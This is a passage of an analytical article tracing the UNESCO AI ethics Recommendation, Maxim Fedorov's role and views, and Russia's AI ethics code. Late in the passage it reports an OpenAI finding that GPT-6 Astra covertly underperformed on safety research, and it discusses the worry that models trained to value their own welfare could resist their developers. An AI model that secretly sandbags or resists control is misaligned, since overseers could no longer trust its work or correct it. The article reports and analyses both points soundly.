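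In the same paragraph, the experts had given humans the final say in life-and-death decisions. Governments extended this to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. GPD quoted the older wording on 30 April, so governments probably made the change in May or June. In its August review, GPD welcomed the new wording on social scoring and surveillance but still found the text too weak on human oversight. It wanted a human to make the decision wherever AI could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

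When the Recommendation appeared, Global Issues pointed out a weakness in its sentence on surveillance. UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents. These countries could accept the sentence with little consequence because nothing in the text is binding.

Governments also added a policy area on communication and information, with advice on content moderation, disinformation and the media. This change must have come from the written comments or the secretariat's revision, before the delegates met, because the experts' draft had ten policy areas and the version that UNESCO sent out in March 2021 already had eleven.

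### A Bulgarian expert's claims, and Fedorov's absence from the record

Another national expert gave a more specific account of her country's influence. Mariana Todorova, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, took part in the drafting and described six Bulgarian amendments in BTA's *UNESCO Draft Recommendations on AI Ethics Include Six Bulgarian Redactions*, a report by Bulgaria's national news agency. They concerned:

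- telling consumers when a product or service comes from AI or with its help
- informed consent for monitoring through wearable or implanted devices
- protecting students' cognitive abilities and sensitive information
- equal access to data for all countries and regions
- preventing monopolies
- monitoring the influence of AI that media providers use

Two of these closely match sentences that governments added to the experts' draft. In paragraph 38, they added that AI actors should inform users when a service is provided "with the assistance of AI systems". In paragraph 104, they added that AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities and without extracting sensitive information". The point about media probably matches a change in paragraph 62, where governments added media to a list of sensitive uses that need monitoring.

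Her other claims are harder to accept in full. The experts had already asked governments to prevent monopolies in AI and required informed consent from patients whose data AI systems analyse. Todorova also said that the text covered the labour market because Bulgaria and several other countries insisted on it, but the experts' September draft already had a policy area on the economy and labour. Bulgaria may have strengthened these passages without introducing the ideas.

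UNESCO's rapporteur did not mention Bulgaria, so a state could influence the text without appearing in the report. The same could be true of Russia. But Todorova named additions that a reader can look for in the text, while Fedorov's main claims from 2020 were about phrases his side had kept out. A phrase that never reached a published draft is much harder to trace.

No public record found so far shows that Fedorov attended either session in 2021 or commented on them. The rapporteur named no delegates except the meeting's officers, so he could have attended without being named. He could also have helped prepare Russia's position through the Russian AI committee for UNESCO, but there is no evidence that he did. The fact that changes at this stage suited him does not show that he brought them about.

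### Adoption in November 2021

The Director-General submitted the negotiated text to the General Conference as UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The conference met in Paris from 9 to 24 November. Apart from small style corrections, it left the clauses on legal personality, responsibility, human-like machines and scientific research as the committee had agreed them in June.

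The Recommendation's date of adoption is best given as 23 November 2021, which appears on the cover of UNESCO's official publication and in the opening clause, by which the member states adopted the text. A UNESCO web page reproduced in IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* gives 24 November, the last day of the conference. Azoulay presented the Recommendation to journalists on 25 November, when UNESCO officials acknowledged that the negotiations had involved "difficult conversations", as Global Issues reported. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) gave 25 November as the date of adoption and mistakenly called the text a first draft.

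## Fedorov's UNESCO-related work since adoption and how his 2020 views stand in 2026

After the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, national governments had to carry it out. Fedorov's only documented part in this work so far is moderating a conference session in Moscow in October 2023, where he repeated that AI must not become a subject of law. By late 2026, much of what he said in 2020 about AI's abilities was out of date, but it was still unsettled who should be responsible for the harm AI does and whether people could owe it anything.

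### His posts and an award

After Skoltech, Fedorov went on to run other institutions. A photo caption by Bogodvid (2022) names Maxim Fyodorov, almost certainly the same man, as rector of Sirius University of Science and Technology. He took part in a session on AI in education on 1 December 2022.

In the summer of 2023 the Russian science ministry made Fedorov acting director of the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. T-invariant's *Acting deputy director of IPPI RAS became a scientist*, an article about one of his deputies, describes an open conflict between Fedorov and the staff, still going on in September 2024, and says that many leading scientists left or lost their jobs. Its author, the physicist Andrey Rostovtsev, worked at the institute and was not a neutral observer. The institute dismissed him in May 2025, officially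 for absenteeism, according to The New Times' *Founder of the free community «Dissernet» physicist Andrey Rostovtsev was fired* (2025). Neither article connects the conflict with UNESCO or AI ethics.

Startup Village says Fedorov received an honorary diploma and a medal from "the Commission for UNESCO", presumably Russia's, but gives no date or reason. The award may well recognise his work on the Recommendation, but if it came from a Russian state commission, it does not show what UNESCO or the other experts thought of his contribution.

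It is unclear whether Fedorov is still executive secretary of the Russian AI committee for UNESCO. The organisers of the 2023 conference, who included the national commission that the committee sits under, introduced him only by his institute and academy membership. The committee may still exist. The Alliance for AI, a Russian industry group, has carried a headline about a "Committee on AI Ethics" meeting at the Foreign Ministry, and Skoltech used nearly the same name for Fedorov's committee.

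### The Moscow conference of October 2023

On 27 October 2023, MGIMO's AI centre held a half-day conference on how countries were carrying out the Recommendation. The programme, MGIMO's *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation* (2023), lists two sessions. Fedorov moderated one, on the role AI ethics should play in global governance. Abramova, his co-author in 2020, moderated the other, on ethics codes and strategies in the Eurasian Economic Union, an economic bloc of Russia and four other former Soviet states.

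According to a three-sentence summary by Pankova (2023) in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, Fedorov said that AI must remain an object of law, because if it became a subject, "human subjectivity will be jeopardized". He said that an invented technology could have no subjectivity, but that some countries and experts disagreed because of the interests of individual corporations and others. He wanted an international discussion to bring out what was "really contained between the lines".

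His position was the same as in 2020, but in this summary he no longer mentions vengeful drones, technofascism or Asian religious traditions. His new argument about human subjectivity is incomplete, because people did not lose their legal standing when companies gained it. He would also have to show that AI would take over decisions or responsibilities that belong to people.

Fedorov still saw opponents abroad two years after UNESCO's members had accepted the advice against legal personality for AI. Japan's request in 2021 to keep the question open gives this view some support, but he named no country this time.

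Pankova reports that the other speakers in his session talked about different subjects, including technological sovereignty, trust in AI systems and the training of diplomats. Two speakers elsewhere in the conference came closer to his subject. S. A. Zakharova, from the Russian president's office, saw "a risk of losing man as an entity". Valeria Sokolchik, a Belarusian bioethicist, listed "new subjectivity" among the problems that AI raises in medicine.

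These are Fedorov's latest public remarks on AI ethics found so far. Pankova also cites an article on UNESCO and AI ethics by Fedorov and Y. A. Lindre, but it may not be later work, because its title and publisher match those of an article Fedorov and Tsvetkov published in November 2020.

### Russia's AI ethics code

Several officials told the conference that Russia had been early to act on AI ethics. Tatyana Dovgalenko, executive secretary of the national commission for UNESCO, said Russia had begun to carry out the Recommendation before its adoption, through a national code of AI ethics. Zakharova called the code an important contribution to the Recommendation. Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission that implements the code, said that in 2021 Russia and China had made clear that they had their own frameworks and that others should take these into account.

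The dates fit Dovgalenko's claim better than Zakharova's. Governments settled the wording of the Recommendation in June 2021, and large Russian companies signed the code in late October, about four weeks before the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO's text could therefore have influenced the code. The finished code came too late to influence the Recommendation, although Russian delegates may have drawn on an earlier draft of the code. Kommersant (2021) traced the code to Russia's own AI strategy and a federal AI project, so Russia would probably have produced a code without UNESCO.

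The two documents overlap on responsibility but differ in whom they address.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | Russian code |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Mainly governments | Companies, universities and other bodies that sign it |
| Force | Not binding | Voluntary, and for civil uses only |
| Responsibility | Always traceable to a person or an existing legal entity | Always with a human, who may not hand moral choices to AI |
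| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Users can identify AI that imitates a living being, and can refuse it | Required where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake |
| Follow-up | Assessments and reports by states | An ethics officer at each signatory and a national commission |

The code also places the use of strong AI under state control and encourages companies to work together against its possible threats. Fedorov had considered strong AI too remote to deserve such attention.

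Fedorov has no documented role in developing the code. According to Kommersant, the Alliance for AI, whose members include Sberbank, and the government's Analytical Center developed it. Skoltech was among the first signatories, but that does not show that he was involved. Alliance for AI's *AI Ethics Code* lists Abramova as a member of its commission and co-head of a working group on risk assessment. Fedorov is not among the commission's members.

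The code had more than 250 signatories in October 2023 and 1,294 by April 2026. It has spread widely, but a signatory can appoint an ethics officer and change little else. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, judged Russia's ethical regulation of AI as a whole "unimpressive so far". They found Russia's policies later and more reactive than those of the United States, the EU and China. Litvak teaches at MGIMO, where the officials had praised Russia's early start. Russia had a national code shortly before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, but Kommersant counted 20 countries with similar documents by then.

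### The Recommendation in practice

UNESCO published its two main tools for carrying out the Recommendation in August 2023, according to Pankova. One is a readiness assessment, which examines a country's laws, institutions, economy, culture, education and science so that UNESCO can tailor its help. The other is an ethical impact assessment, meant to help organisations that buy AI systems check them against the Recommendation.

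By late 2023 some regions had also begun to organise. A forum in Namibia in September 2022 set up a body to coordinate the work in southern Africa. UNESCO was helping Colombia, Mexico and El Salvador to prepare. Latin American and Caribbean governments signed a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in October 2023. Dovgalenko said UNESCO's first report on how states were carrying out the Recommendation was due in 2025.

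These facts do not show how many countries had completed an assessment by 2026, or whether any had changed a law because of one. The advice that mattered most to Fedorov, against giving AI legal personality, is easier to follow than the rest because a government that has never granted it does not need to change anything.

### His 2020 forecasts

In his interview with Tolstukhina, Fedorov said that strong AI would not appear "for another 50 to 100 years (if at all)", which means 2070 at the earliest. Other Russian specialists, at a forum that Kommersant covered in November 2021, expected it sooner, with estimates ranging from seven years to several decades. Kirill Kaem of the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology companies, thought it would take at least 15 years.

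Fedorov also saw no "qualitative breakthroughs" in AI. He listed image recognition, navigation, transport and better sensors as its achievements so far. He left out language, although a month earlier OpenAI had published GPT-3, a model that could write fluent text on almost any subject.

That assessment is now obsolete. A single general-purpose model can write software, do research mathematics and work through long tasks on its own. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, OpenAI established how many steps a computer needs for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in the standard model of such calculations. Andreas Maier described the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

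His date for strong AI is harder to judge because people use the term in two ways. If it means general human-level ability, 2070 now looks much too late, even though the best models remain uneven. The research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. But the specialists at the 2021 forum understood strong AI as a system with an "inner I" that makes its own choices. Better performance does not show that such a system exists, so in that sense the forecast remains open.

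The new mathematics contradicts his remark on Skoltech's AI strategy page that AI trained on data only analyses what people already know. Mathematicians also build proofs from known results, so a proof can be new even if the models only recombine what people already knew.

His related warning that people should not let AI judge new knowledge has held up better. In mathematics, a separate program can check each step of a proof by fixed rules, as one did for OpenAI's result, so nobody has to rely on the model's judgement. Most research has no such check, and Epoch AI found that models struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

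He was more hopeful about chemistry. He told Tolstukhina that researchers had studied about 100 million compounds out of perhaps 10⁶⁰ possible ones, and that AI could be "our navigator" among the rest. Five months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Predicting protein shapes helps chemists design drugs, one of the uses he had in mind, though it is a different task from searching for new compounds.

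The claim most closely tied to Fedorov's ethics was that an algorithm's creator, not the algorithm, "dictates our rules and desires". Developers have less control than this suggests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company had not found the exact cause. This does not show that the model has a self. It also does not weaken Fedorov's view of responsibility, because lawmakers can hold developers liable for harm regardless of fault.

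### The standing of AI in 2026

Fedorov predicted in 2020 that people would start to say we should not hurt AI. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them from 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

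The ban confirms part of his prediction, but it is a company's rule for its customers. It gives Claude no legal rights, and it does not shift liability from Anthropic to the model, which was the outcome Fedorov feared most.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He expects models to become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters.

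Fedorov blamed corporate interests for the idea that AI could be a subject. The disagreement between Anthropic and Microsoft makes that explanation less convincing, since both companies sell AI and would gain from avoiding liability. Commercial motives may still influence either company's position.

Suleyman's argument about control does not depend on his view of consciousness. Even if a model could suffer, training it to value its own welfare might be risky. That risk would be a reason for caution in training, but it would not make cruelty to the model acceptable. A company can forbid users to abuse a model without teaching the model to resist its developers.

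The advances of 2026 weaken Fedorov's reply that machines with a moral claim on us are too remote to discuss. They do not settle whether a model can suffer, because a system could prove theorems without feeling anything. To keep his position, Fedorov would need to argue that no machine could have interests of its own, or that human control should come first even if one did.
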